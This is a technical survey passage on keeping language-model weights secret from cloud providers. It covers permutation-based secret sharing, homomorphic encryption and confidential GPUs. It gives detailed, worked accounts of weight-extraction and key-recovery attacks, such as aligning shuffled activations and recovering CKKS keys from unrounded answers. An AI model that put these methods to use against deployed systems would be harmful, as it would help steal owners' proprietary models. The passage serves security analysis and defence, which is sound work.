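STIP gives the embedding table to users and keeps it from the provider. Luo and colleagues considered giving users the table a weakness and withheld it from them, but their embedding step requires both servers to have the permuted version. The provider can therefore look up any token in that version and run the result through the permuted layers on its own GPU, without secret shares or the owner's help. The permutations cancel as they do in STIP.

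The permutations also cancel at the output layer. GPT-2 uses its embedding table again as the output layer, so the provider can compute (yπ)(W_Eπ)ᵀ = yW_Eᵀ, where W_E is the table and y is the last layer's output. The table has one row per token, and Centaur doesn't reorder the rows, so the scores come out in the normal vocabulary order. If a model has a separate output layer, both servers multiply their shares by it in Centaur's final step, and that layer is also in readable form. The provider therefore has a working copy of the model before the first user sends a prompt.

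Luo and colleagues assume that the provider doesn't collude with a user to obtain the weights. Every user knows π, so a provider that opens an account can restore the original order of the embedding table, the attention matrices and the normalization vectors. Only the hidden units of the feed-forward steps stay shuffled, and their order doesn't affect the model's answers. Even without collusion, the provider can steal a working copy of the model, and collusion brings that copy very close to the owner's original files.

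If the owner fine-tuned a public base model, the provider could probably find π without a user. Each column of GPT-2's embedding table contains 50,257 numbers, one per token, which should be plenty to match it with the same column of the public table. Centaur doesn't scale or mask the weights, so the provider would then have their exact values.

The formal argument that the weights stay secret is again the 1/d! chance of guessing a permutation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that permutation can't provide theoretical security and rely on experiments instead, but all their attacks try to recover users' prompts rather than the weights.

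Three existing attacks recovered little more text from Centaur's permuted activations than from random numbers. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, then recovered nearly all of the text with a method designed for shuffled data. The attacker runs the model on every possible first token, sorts each set of activations by size, and picks the token whose sorted activations are closest to the observed ones, also sorted. Sorting removes the effect of the shuffle. The attacker repeats this for each later token. Even when the order of the tokens was also shuffled, the attack perfectly recovered 97.6 to 99.9 percent of 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, depending on the layer and on whether the model was Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1. The attacker needs to know the weights, but the permuted weights that Centaur's provider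 has are enough. The published version, *Hidden No More*, proposes splitting each prompt among several machines instead.

Centaur doesn't save the owner much computation either. The owner's server multiplies its share of the activations by every weight matrix, which takes as much arithmetic as running those layers on the unprotected model. An owner with enough hardware for this could serve the model without giving the provider anything. Centaur makes more sense as a way to hide users' prompts from the owner, if we ignore the attack by Thomas and colleagues.

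### PermLLM shows shuffled activations to the user

Secret-sharing the weights as well could repair Centaur, but only if the provider can't work out the weights from shuffled activations. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider such activations "quite safe to reveal" in *PermLLM*, but their system reveals them to the user instead of a provider. The owner runs one machine, which holds the weights in readable form, and the user runs the other. A third party prepares the triples.

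At each nonlinear step, the owner picks a new random order, and a short protocol gives the user the activations in that order. The user applies the function and returns the result in secret-shared form. This takes three rounds of messages, compared with about 200 for GELU in PUMA. PermLLM, running ChatGLM-6B (about 6 billion parameters), generated a token every 3 seconds over a 1 Gbps connection with a 10-millisecond round trip.

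The shuffle has to protect the weights from the user, because someone who saw a linear layer's inputs and outputs in their true order could solve for its weights. Zheng and colleagues point out that 4,096 numbers can be ordered in more than 2⁴³²⁵⁰ ways, and conclude that the chance of guessing the right order is negligible.

PermLLM also gives the user some information about the weights directly. To run faster on GPUs, it hides the weights with floating-point masks about 100 times as large as they are, instead of uniform masks modulo a fixed number, so a masked matrix has a correlation of about 0.01 with the original. This correlation is far too small to reveal any single weight, but a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, which is enough to identify the public base model that the owner started from.

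### Aligning the shuffles

The attack by Li and colleagues (ACL 2026), outlined in the section on STIP, recovers weights from systems like PermLLM. It matches shuffled lists of almost equal activations, so the user first needs many such lists.

Users can't normally make small changes to the activations, because a prompt consists of whole tokens. Li and colleagues found that rounding errors can produce such changes. Secret-sharing systems such as PUMA scale numbers down after each multiplication, and common protocols for doing so introduce a random error in the last bit. With the usual 18 bits of precision, that error is about 2⁻¹⁸, or 0.000004. If the user sends the same prompt again, the activations are therefore almost the same, but in a new order. The user can do this while following the protocol exactly.

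Suppose a linear layer has two inputs, a and b, and computes 3a + b. For the first query, the user sees the shuffled inputs (5.00, 2.00) and the output 11.00. For the second, it sees (2.01, 5.00) and 11.03. Matching the closest values changes the second list to (5.00, 2.01), and the user can solve for the two weights:

```
5.00u + 2.00v = 11.00
5.00u + 2.01v = 11.03
```

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.01v = 0.03, so v = 3 and u = 1.

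For long lists, matching each value separately could assign two values to the same partner. Li and colleagues instead treat the matching as an assignment problem, which gives each value exactly one partner and minimizes the sum of the squared differences. The Hungarian algorithm solves this problem exactly. In lists of 512 to 3,072 numbers, it misplaced at most four numbers on average at 18-bit precision.

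Solving the equations is the more error-prone part because the lists are so similar. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the second output would change v from 3 to 4. To reduce such errors, the attack uses 16 times as many queries as the model's largest layer dimension and ignores directions in which the inputs hardly vary. That is 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. Each query collects data for all the layers at once.

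The errors in the recovered weights, mostly between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² in L1 norm, made the models noticeably worse, but at most six minutes of training restored nearly all the lost performance.

| Perplexity | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered model | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Recovered model after brief training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The estimated query cost of under one dollar per model assumes OpenAI's ordinary prices and very short answers. A service that runs every query through secret sharing would have to charge more, but only a much higher price would deter anyone from stealing a valuable model.

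### Why the true order doesn't matter

In the example, the user found the weights (1, 3) for inputs in the order (5, 2). The true weights are (3, 1) for inputs in the order (2, 5). Both give 11, and the user never finds out which order is the original.

The same is true of a whole network. For each layer, the attacker picks one shuffled list as a reference and reorders the others to match it. The recovered matrix is πᵀWπ′, where π and π′ are the unknown orders of the layer's inputs and outputs. The next layer's recovered matrix begins with π′ᵀ, which cancels the π′ as in STIP. The attacker only has to use the same reference order on both sides of each connection.

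The attack on PermLLM itself is limited in the attention layers because PermLLM never reveals the queries, keys and values, even in shuffled form, so the user can't solve for their matrices one at a time. Li and colleagues could still recover the combined effect of the value and output matrices, with differences of up to 0.14 on GPT-2. They couldn't recover the combined query and key matrix, which has 768² = 589,824 unknown entries per head. An attacker with the public base model could try using its query and key matrices instead and then training the resulting model, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

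The models were also small, and recovery becomes less accurate as models grow. PermLLM's ChatGLM-6B has about 50 times as many weights as GPT-2. The results refute the claim that shuffling makes activations safe to reveal, but they don't show that someone could copy a model with billions of weights this way.

### Reading columns through encryption

In a 2026 paper at the ESORICS conference, Kim and Lee attacked a different kind of system. Their main target was SAFHIRE, described in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025). In SAFHIRE, the user encrypts the activations, and the model owner's server multiplies them by its weights without decrypting them. The server shuffles the encrypted results and returns them. The user decrypts them, applies ReLU, encrypts them again and sends them back for the next layer.

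SAFHIRE's designers argued that the shuffle and the encryption's small random errors together protect the weights. Kim and Lee showed that the errors add no protection, because the user can remove them by rounding. The correct results are always multiples of a known step size, and decryption works only if the errors are smaller than half a step.

To read a column of weights, the user sends a 1 for one input and 0 for all the others. Suppose the column is (3, −1, 2), in units of the step size. The user might receive (2.2, 2.9, −1.3) and round it to (2, 3, −1). A layer with d inputs takes d queries, plus one with every input set to 0 to find the biases. For ResNet-20, an image classifier with 21 linear layers, this took 5,712 queries, and every recovered value was exact.

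The attack tells the user that the column contains −1, 2 and 3, but not which output each weight belongs to. In the first layer, the user knows which input each column belongs to. In later layers, the server also undoes the previous shuffle before multiplying, so the user gets all the columns without knowing which input each belongs to. If a layer has a bias, the user gets the sums of weights and biases, which it can't always separate.

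Kim and Lee sort each column's values, so their method also works when the server uses a new shuffle for every query. The sorted columns don't determine the matrix, even up to a reordering of its rows and columns, because sorting removes the information about which values belong to the same row. Their result is therefore weaker than that of Li and colleagues, who recovered working weights.

However, SAFHIRE may leak more than the sorted columns. According to Kim and Lee, it keeps the same shuffles for a whole session. All the columns of a layer would then arrive with their rows in the same order, so a user who didn't sort them would have the complete matrix, with only the order of its rows and columns changed. Because each layer's output order is the next layer's input order, these matrices should fit together into a working copy of the model.

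Sorted columns are enough to identify a model. Kim and Lee told 20 separately trained versions of ResNet-20 apart without error. They also report that the information improved distillation by up to 3.1 percentage points. But column lengths from a different model helped almost as much, so most of the gain didn't come from information specific to the target model.

When more noise raised errors to 100 times the normal limit, ResNet-20 kept its accuracy of 82.2 percent, but Kim and Lee could still identify all 20 versions. At 1,000 times the limit, identification failed, but accuracy fell to 59 percent. An attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers, and at that noise level, five repetitions reduced the mean error from 0.92 to 0.38.

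### When the provider is the attacker

In both attacks, the attacker is a user and the owner runs the server. If the owner rents the server for PermLLM or SAFHIRE, the provider can copy the weights from memory without sending any queries. The published query counts and costs therefore don't apply to a curious provider.

Neither attack directly threatens Centaur. Its users see only the final answers, and the method of Li and colleagues would give its provider only permuted weights, which the provider already has from the owner.

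The method for aligning shuffled lists does carry over, because it works for anyone who holds the lists. Suppose the owner repaired Centaur by secret-sharing the weights between two servers but still showed the provider shuffled activations. If the order stayed the same from query to query, the provider could skip alignment, collect the inputs and outputs of a linear layer from ordinary traffic, and solve for the weights. If the order changed every time, the provider could open a user account and repeat a prompt to align the lists. It might not need the account, since many services put the same instructions before every prompt. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so those instructions would produce almost the same activations in every request.

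Kim and Lee's method is harder to apply to Centaur because it requires inputs with a single 1, which a semi-honest provider can't insert into the computation. A provider willing to break the protocol could insert them, since it computes the nonlinear steps and could return shares of any vector. Centaur has no check that would detect this.

Li and colleagues suggest also computing normalization on shared numbers, while still revealing the shuffled inputs to SoftMax and GELU. Either the input or the output of every linear layer would then stay hidden, so an attacker couldn't set up the equations. They expect this to slow inference only slightly, because normalization needs only one reciprocal square root per token. In a repaired Centaur, this change would block the same attack by the provider, but the owner would still have to secret-share the weights and give up the faster linear layers. Nobody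 appears to have built or attacked such a system.

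## Homomorphic encryption: computing on encrypted weights

With homomorphic encryption, one provider could hold all the weights and compute on them without being able to read them. With PUMA, the owner needs several providers that don't collude.

In most systems described as encrypted inference, the user encrypts the prompt and the server multiplies it by unencrypted weights. *Cerium* (2025), which runs such computations on several GPUs, assumes that the server holds the weights unencrypted. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the normal case in private language-model inference. The prompt stays hidden, but a provider that runs the server can copy the weights from its memory. To hide them from the provider, the owner has to encrypt the weights too.

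### Encrypting one weight

In LWE-based encryption, the key holder hides a number by adding a product that nobody else can compute. Suppose that all arithmetic is modulo 100,000, so only the last five digits count, and that the secret key is s = 321. To encrypt the weight 3, the owner first multiplies it by 100, so that small errors won't matter. It then picks a random number, a = 41,207, and a small error, 1, and computes

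b = 41,207 × 321 + 300 + 1 = 27,748 (modulo 100,000)

The provider receives the pair (41,207, 27,748). Anyone with the key can subtract 41,207 × 321 from 27,748 to get 301, and divide by 100 to get 3.01. In the same way, the input 2 with an error of 2 becomes (68,514, 93,196). The provider can compute on these pairs without the key.

| Operation | What the provider gets | After decryption | Correct answer |
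|---|---|---|---|
| Add the weight and the input | 9,721 and 20,944 | 503, or 5.03 | 5 |
| Multiply the weight by a readable 4 | 64,828 and 10,992 | 1,204, or 12.04 | 12 |
| Multiply the weight by the input | 56,398, 54,044 and 2,608 | 60,802, or 6.08 | 6 |

For the first two operations, the provider adds the pairs or multiplies both numbers by 4. Multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder. The decrypted values are b₁ − a₁s and b₂ − a₂s, and their product is

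b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

The provider therefore has three numbers instead of two, and decryption also requires s². Further multiplications would add more numbers. To prevent this, the key holder publishes an encryption of s², which the provider uses to turn the three numbers back into a pair. Cryptographers call this step relinearization.

The product also has a scale of 10,000, because both factors had a scale of 100. The provider corrects this by rescaling, which divides the encrypted numbers and the modulus by 100. The value is now about 608 modulo 1,000. It can't be multiplied by another number of similar size, because the result would be far larger than 1,000.

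Real schemes start with a much larger modulus, which allows a fixed number of successive multiplications, called levels. When the levels run out, the provider uses bootstrapping, which means running the decryption formula under encryption with an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new encryption of the same value with most of the levels restored, and the provider never sees the value.

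Anyone could break this example by trying all 100,000 keys. Real keys have thousands of entries.

### CKKS

Most homomorphic systems for language models use CKKS, a 2017 scheme named after its four designers. By design, its results include small errors like those in the table, much like the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. This suits neural networks, which rarely need exact arithmetic.

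CKKS uses a version of LWE in which polynomials replace the lists of numbers, so one ciphertext can hold many values. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for private inference in which each ciphertext holds 32,768 values and the modulus is 1,743 bits long. A ciphertext with all its levels is therefore about 28.6 MB, or 870 bytes per value.

The provider can add or multiply two ciphertexts value by value in a single operation. Adding up values within one ciphertext takes longer, because the provider first has to align them with an operation called a rotation. Matrix multiplication consists largely of such sums, and much of the research is about arranging matrices to need fewer rotations. MOAI needs 9,648 rotations for all the matrix multiplications in BERT-Base, compared with 22,224 for an earlier system, THOR.

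CKKS can only add and multiply, so designers have to replace activation functions with polynomials that approximate them. For GELU, MOAI uses a polynomial of degree 23 that is accurate for inputs between −20 and 10. A polynomial can be very inaccurate outside its range, so designers have to know how large the activation function's inputs get.

### Multiplying two encrypted matrices

A CKKS encryption of a matrix M consists of two matrices, A and B, with SA + B ≈ M, where S contains the secret key. To multiply M by an unencrypted weight matrix U, the provider computes two ordinary matrix products, AU and BU. If U is also encrypted, as A′ and B′, the provider has to compute four products (AA′, AB′, BA′ and BB′) and then rearrange and relinearize the results.

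Bae and colleagues timed both cases for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on one processor thread. The multiplication took 6.78 seconds when one matrix was readable and 41.2 seconds when both were encrypted. Encrypting both also made the result less precise, with about 9 correct bits instead of 13.

LLaMA-7B's layers contain as many weights as 386 such matrices. At these speeds, one thread would need 4.4 hours to multiply them all by the encrypted activations for 4,096 tokens, compared with 44 minutes if the weights were readable. Attention scores, activation functions and bootstrapping would add to these times, but a server with many threads or a GPU would be much faster.

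Chatbots generate one token at a time, which means multiplying a matrix by a single vector. Bae and colleagues adapted an encryption format for this from Gentry, Sahai and Waters's *Homomorphic Encryption from Learning with Errors*. If an input v is encrypted as (a, b), then v ≈ b − as, so its product with a weight w is about bw − a(ws). Since the weights don't change, the owner can encrypt w and ws once, in advance. The provider multiplies these encryptions by b and a, which it can read, and gets an ordinary pair without an s² term. This takes four products, but with numbers about twice as long, because a and b are large and would otherwise magnify the errors. For large square matrices, Bae and colleagues expect this method to be about half as fast as their other one.

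*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (Gentry and Lee, 2025) presents a new scheme in which multiplying encrypted matrices is a basic operation. It uses four ordinary products and needs no rotations. In a March 2026 talk, Gentry and Lee (2026) reported that multiplying 16 pairs of 128 × 128 matrices on one processor thread took 11.6 seconds when both matrices in a pair were encrypted and 4.2 seconds when one was readable. An RTX 4090 graphics card did the fully encrypted version in about half a second.

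Encrypted weights also need more storage. With the 54-bit modulus that Bae and colleagues used, each weight takes two 54-bit numbers. A model with 7 billion weights would need 95 GB, compared with 14 GB in the usual 16-bit format. At MOAI's full modulus, it would need about 6 TB. Some of this increase occurs even with unencrypted weights, because systems often store them as polynomials to save time. Storing them this way in *AEGIS* (2026) cut the time for one BERT multiplication from 354 to 270 seconds. A ciphertext contains two polynomials, so encrypting such weights would double their size.

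### Complete models, with readable weights

The inference times in this table are for systems that encrypt only the prompt and let the server read the model's weights.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, 2025 | BERT-Base | 128 | One A100 | 10 min |
| Powerformer, 2025 | BERT-Base with simpler SoftMax and LayerNorm | 128 | One A100 | 5.7 min |
| MOAI, 2026 | BERT-Base | 128 | One A100 | 4.7 min |
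| MOAI, 2026 | BERT-Base | 128 | One H200 | 2.4 min |
| MOAI, 2026 | LLaMA-3-8B | 8 | One GPU | 3.7 min |
| Cerium, 2025 | Llama-3-8B | 128 | Eight B200s | 2.2 min |
| FESC, 2026 | Mamba-2, 12 layers | 2,048 | One A100 | 77 min |

The table leaves out NEXUS, also from 2025, because its designers timed only the separate parts. Zhang and colleagues explain that these parts use incompatible data formats and that the published times don't include converting between them. NEXUS also leaves the weights readable.

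MOAI's times are averages over a batch. On the H200, it processed 256 inputs together in about ten hours, so a user who sent one prompt would have to wait that long. The LLaMA time is also a batch average, calculated by adding separate measurements. A full batch would contain 4,096 prompts of eight tokens each and take more than ten days.

*FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses Mamba-2, a different kind of model, to avoid attention, whose computation grows with the square of the text's length. It also computes the nonlinear steps with secret sharing between the user and the server, so the user has to stay online. On one GPU, it was faster than AEGIS on four GPUs for a text of the same length.

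Large clusters have reduced waiting times considerably. By March 2026, another group had processed 128 encrypted tokens in 15 seconds on eight consumer RTX 5090 cards, and each further token took about one second. But Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 20 CKKS systems with up to 8 billion parameters and found that they still ran roughly 10,000 times slower than unencrypted models. Only a fifth of the systems ran an unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted.

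### What encrypting the weights would add

The best measurements with encrypted weights, such as those by Bae and colleagues and by Gentry and Lee, are for single matrix multiplications. In the two comparisons described above, encrypting the second matrix made the multiplication 6.1 times slower for Bae and colleagues and 2.7 times slower for Gentry and Lee. Bae and colleagues also measured a 9.7-times slowdown for 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. We can use MOAI's timings to estimate roughly how slowdowns of 6.1 and 2.7 times would affect a complete model.

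On the H200, MOAI spent 18 percent of its time for BERT-Base multiplying by weights and 74 percent bootstrapping. If those multiplications became 2.7 to 6.1 times slower, the time per input would rise from 2.4 minutes to between 3.1 and 4.5. For LLaMA-3-8B, the multiplications took up 80 percent of the time, so the same slowdown would raise the total from 3.7 minutes to between 9 and 19.

These estimates are probably too low, because MOAI's fast multiplication relies on readable weights. It multiplies a whole ciphertext by one weight at a time. If the weights were encrypted, each would need its own ciphertext, and BERT-Base has 85 million weights in its layers. To avoid that, the designers would have to arrange the matrices differently and spend time on rotations or format conversions. Still, most of the slowdown comes from computing on encrypted data at all, and encrypting the weights as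 well would make the system several times slower.

Some systems encrypt part of a transformer's weights. *Felid* (November 2026) fine-tunes a transformer on encrypted data and multiplies encrypted activations by an encrypted matrix in the final classifier. The server can't avoid such multiplications because weights trained on encrypted data are themselves encrypted.

An owner who fine-tuned a public model could save time by leaving the public weights readable and encrypting only a small low-rank addition to each matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an addition of rank 16, the owner would encrypt 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The provider would know the base model but not the private changes. As with private additions kept in an enclave, the changes have to be small enough to fit in the low-rank addition.

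### Who holds the key

In ordinary encrypted inference, the user holds the secret key, because only the user should read the answer. This doesn't work for encrypted weights. If the owner encrypted the weights under a user's key, a provider with a user account could decrypt the whole model.

In *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, Zama, which sells homomorphic-encryption software, gives the key problem as one reason to leave the weights readable. It also warns that multiplying two encrypted numbers is "orders-of-magnitude slower" than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one, although the matrix tests above found a much smaller difference. Zama advises running the model on a server that the owner trusts, which doesn't help an owner who has to rent a server from a provider it distrusts.

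The simplest alternative is for the owner to hold the key. *slytHErin* (2023) supports this for a customer who wants to try a model before buying it. The customer receives the encrypted model, runs it on unencrypted data and sends the encrypted result to the owner, who decrypts it without learning the true result. For example, the customer can add a random mask to the result before sending it and subtract the mask after decryption.

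When the provider and the user are separate, users would encrypt their prompts with the owner's public key. The owner would have to be online to decrypt the answers, but decryption takes very little computation compared with running the model. In Centaur, by contrast, the owner did as much matrix multiplication as the model requires. The drawback of using the owner's key is that the owner could read any prompt the provider passed to it.

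An enclave can hold the key instead of the owner. In *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference* (2022), the enclave generates the keys after the owner checks its attestation. The owner encrypts the weights and the user encrypts the inputs with the enclave's public key. The unprotected part of the server computes on the encrypted data, and the enclave decrypts only the result. The enclave does little computation, but anyone who extracts its private key can read every weight.

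The owner and the user can also split the key so that decryption requires both. In the toy example, the owner might hold 100 and the user 221, which add up to the key, 321. To decrypt the sum (9,721, 20,944), the owner computes 9,721 × 100 = 72,100 and the user computes 9,721 × 221 = 48,341, both modulo 100,000. Subtracting both results from 20,944, again modulo 100,000, gives 503, as before. The owner alone can't read prompts, and the user can't read weights even with the provider's help. But if each user has a different joint key, the owner has to encrypt the whole model again for each of them or convert it from one key to another.

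Multi-key encryption avoids this. The owner encrypts the weights under its own key s, and each user encrypts prompts under their own key t. The product of a weight and an input is (b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂t), which contains terms with s, t and st, so decrypting it requires both keys. The owner encrypts the model only once, but the provider has to handle the extra terms. *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020) surveys such schemes, along with joint keys and methods for converting ciphertexts between keys.

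| Who can decrypt | The owner alone | The user alone | The provider and a user together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Can't read prompts | Can read the weights if it obtains them | Can read all the weights |
| The owner | Can read prompts if it obtains them | Gets only answers | Get whatever the owner decrypts for them |
| An enclave | Can't read prompts | Gets only answers | Get whatever the enclave decrypts, or all the weights if they break it |
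| The owner and the user jointly | Can't read prompts | Gets only answers | Get whatever the owner helps to decrypt |

In the last three cases, a dishonest provider could return some of the encrypted weights in place of an answer. Ciphertexts all look random, so the owner or enclave might decrypt the weights without noticing and send them to the provider's own user account. With 32,768 values per ciphertext, about 214,000 such requests would reveal a 7-billion-parameter model. A semi-honest provider wouldn't do this, but homomorphic encryption doesn't detect a provider that does. Cerium's threat model, for example, excludes servers that return false results.

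If the owner decrypts the scores itself and returns only the chosen token, each request reveals far less. With LLaMA-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits. But the owner then sees the answers, and hiding them better makes it harder for the owner to check what it is decrypting.

### The danger of sharing CKKS answers

In CKKS, decrypted results can leak the key even when the provider computes them honestly. Suppose the provider computes the encrypted sum (9,721, 20,944) and then learns, perhaps through its own user account, that it decrypts to 5.03. The provider then knows that 20,944 − 9,721s = 503 modulo 100,000. It can solve for the key, s = 321, and use it to decrypt every weight.

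The rounded answer, 5, would have led to the wrong key. LWE is hard because of the small errors, and a CKKS answer contains the error along with the result. Someone who knows the ciphertext and the unrounded answer can remove the error and solve for the key with ordinary algebra. A real key has thousands of unknowns, but a real ciphertext also gives thousands of equations, so one unrounded answer can be enough to recover the key.

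Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published this attack in 2021. It matters little in ordinary encrypted inference if users keep their keys and answers private. It is much more serious when the same key protects the weights, because the owner has to give decrypted answers to users who may be working with the provider.

The remedy is to add fresh random noise to each answer before sharing it. The noise has to be much larger than the largest error that could occur, so the system needs extra precision to keep the answers useful. In 2024, Qian Guo and colleagues recovered keys from systems whose noise was sized for typical errors instead. Returning only the chosen token also removes most of the information the attack needs.

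With a split key, the owner has to take the same precaution and add noise to its part of every decryption. In the example above, the owner computed 72,100 from its part of the key. Without noise, anyone who sees that number can divide it by 9,721 modulo 100,000 and get the owner's secret, 100.

### What the provider can still learn

The provider learns nothing about the values of the encrypted weights if the key stays secret and the polynomial version of LWE is hard. Bootstrapping requires the further assumption that it is safe to publish the key encrypted under itself. A public base model doesn't help the provider recover encrypted weights, because the ciphertexts reveal no directions or singular values to compare with those of the base model.

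The provider does see the program it runs, including the number of layers, the matrix sizes and the polynomials that replace the activation functions. The ranges of those polynomials also show roughly how large the model's activations get, which might help identify the base model. Das and colleagues point out that text length, batch size, token count and traffic volume can remain visible even when both the prompt and the weights are encrypted.

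A provider with a user account also gets the decrypted answers. How much those answers reveal depends on where the encrypted part of the model ends. In *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, Folkerts and Tsoutsos examined a design from Zama's Concrete ML library in which the server keeps only one attention head of GPT-2 Small. The user runs the rest of the model, sends encrypted activations to the server and decrypts the head's output. They sent random inputs to the head and trained a copy of it on the results. After 1,000 queries, the copy's mean squared error was 0.0020, and more data reduced it only to 0.0018. The server's weights were unencrypted, but encrypting them wouldn't have stopped the attack, which used only the inputs and the decrypted outputs.

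## Confidential GPUs: encrypted weights unlocked only on attested hardware

A confidential GPU decrypts the weights inside a hardware boundary that the provider isn't supposed to be able to open, then runs the model in the ordinary way. This avoids computing on encrypted numbers, which makes homomorphic encryption slow. The boundary includes the GPU, which ArrowCloak and similar schemes left outside the enclave's protection.

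### Encrypting the weight file

The owner first encrypts the weights so that the provider can store and copy the file but not use it. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) does this by extending Safetensors, a common file format for model weights. Each weight matrix gets its own random key, and a master key encrypts these keys. The header stays readable so that existing software can find each matrix. It also contains the owner's rules for releasing the master key, and a digital signature reveals any tampering with the header. Anyone with the file can see the name, shape and number format of every matrix, which would help to identify the public base model.

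The extra data come to about 0.25 KB per matrix, or 178 KB for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. Loading that model with the NumPy library took 95 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for an unencrypted file. Most of the extra time was spent copying data. For one matrix of about 300 MiB, decryption took 0.06 of the 0.40 seconds.

CryptoTensors protects the file but not the running model. The loader decrypts each matrix when the program first uses it and keeps the result in memory, so a provider that gets the key on an ordinary server also gets the weights. Zhu and colleagues assume the owner has a trustworthy service for releasing keys. That service must release the key only to a machine whose memory the provider can't read.

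### Releasing the key

The provider starts its machine in protected mode. With an Intel or AMD processor, this usually means a confidential virtual machine connected to GPUs in their own confidential mode. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, called a measurement, which changes if the software changes. The CPU then signs a report containing the measurement, and each GPU signs a report on its own state.

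The GPU's signing key is fused into the chip during manufacturing and never exposed to software, firmware or the host system, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. NVIDIA also runs a service that compares the GPU's attestation reports with known-good values.

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a proposed open standard for deciding who gets the key. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released it as a developer preview in September 2026, and OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The owner and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements. When a machine requests the key, the two sides go through these steps:

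1. The key service sends the machine a random number that it will accept only once.
2. The machine creates a temporary pair of encryption keys. Its signed report covers the random number, the software measurement and the public half of the pair. If the policy requires a GPU, the machine sends GPU evidence as well.
3. The key service checks the signatures, the measurement and the random number, and whether anyone has revoked the chips' certificates.
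4. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model key with the temporary public key and sends it to the machine.
5. The machine decrypts the model key and uses it to decrypt the weights inside the protected boundary.

These checks stop most of the obvious ways to cheat.

| What a dishonest provider tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Running altered software | The measurement isn't on the approved list |
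| Sending a report recorded last week | The random number is out of date |
| Passing on a report from someone else's genuine machine | The model key arrives encrypted for that machine, so the provider can't read it |
| Signing a false report with a key extracted from a genuine chip | Every check passes, and the provider gets the model key |

Authorization under WCM also expires. The software must renew it regularly, or else stop serving and erase the key. This depends on the approved software following that rule and having a clock that the provider can't slow or stop.

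The public demonstration tests only the logic of these decisions. When Siddique ran it, the key service released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement. Both requests used synthetic attestation evidence, with no enclave and no model weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the 91 accompanying tests also skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers.

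### Which parts are encrypted

Once the weights reach the GPU, it computes on them in plaintext. Their secrecy then depends on the chip keeping the provider out, and on its maker having designed it well and kept the signing keys safe. The GPU's firmware is closed, so the weights' owner can't fully check this. Homomorphic encryption instead relies on a hard mathematical problem, LWE, to protect the weights during computation.

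*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes what NVIDIA GPUs encrypt in two generations, Hopper (including the H100 and H200) and Blackwell (including the B200 and B300).

| Location of the data | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
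| NVLink connections between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| GPU memory and processor cores | Plaintext | Plaintext |

A GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as its processor. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks unauthorized reads of this memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. The CloakLM paper (Jain et al.) explains that the GPU has to read the weights at high speed for every token, and encryption would slow these reads too much.

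NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. GPUs that share a model normally keep their weights in place and exchange intermediate results, so someone tapping a link would mostly see activations. Zheng and colleagues used similar data to attack a transformer block, but they chose the inputs.

Blackwell's HGX servers protect up to eight GPUs together. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends this protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus in the rack. Beyond the rack, data usually travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet, which confidential computing doesn't encrypt. Jain and colleagues add that a single machine without confidential mode breaks the protection for a model spread over several machines. Running separate copies of a model carries the same risk. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*,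 elsiejang1 points out that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre where the owner runs them.

The owner also has to know how the GPUs are connected. On Hopper's eight-GPU systems, attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches between them. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran several isolated multi-GPU systems on a B300 server but found that attestation of the connecting fabric still had a gap.

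### How much it slows the model

Estimates of the performance overhead vary widely. Jain and colleagues, citing studies from 2024 and 2025, put the added latency at about 10 to 20 percent. This table shows more recent measurements for inference.

| Measured by | Hardware and model | Software | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters | SGLang, adapted | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |
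| Yin and Wang | B300, language-model serving | Not adapted | 13–27% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | B300, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6 | Adapted | As little as 1% more time per token |
| Verma and Drean | Hopper and Blackwell, several settings | vLLM, not adapted | From 30% to over 100% more time per token |

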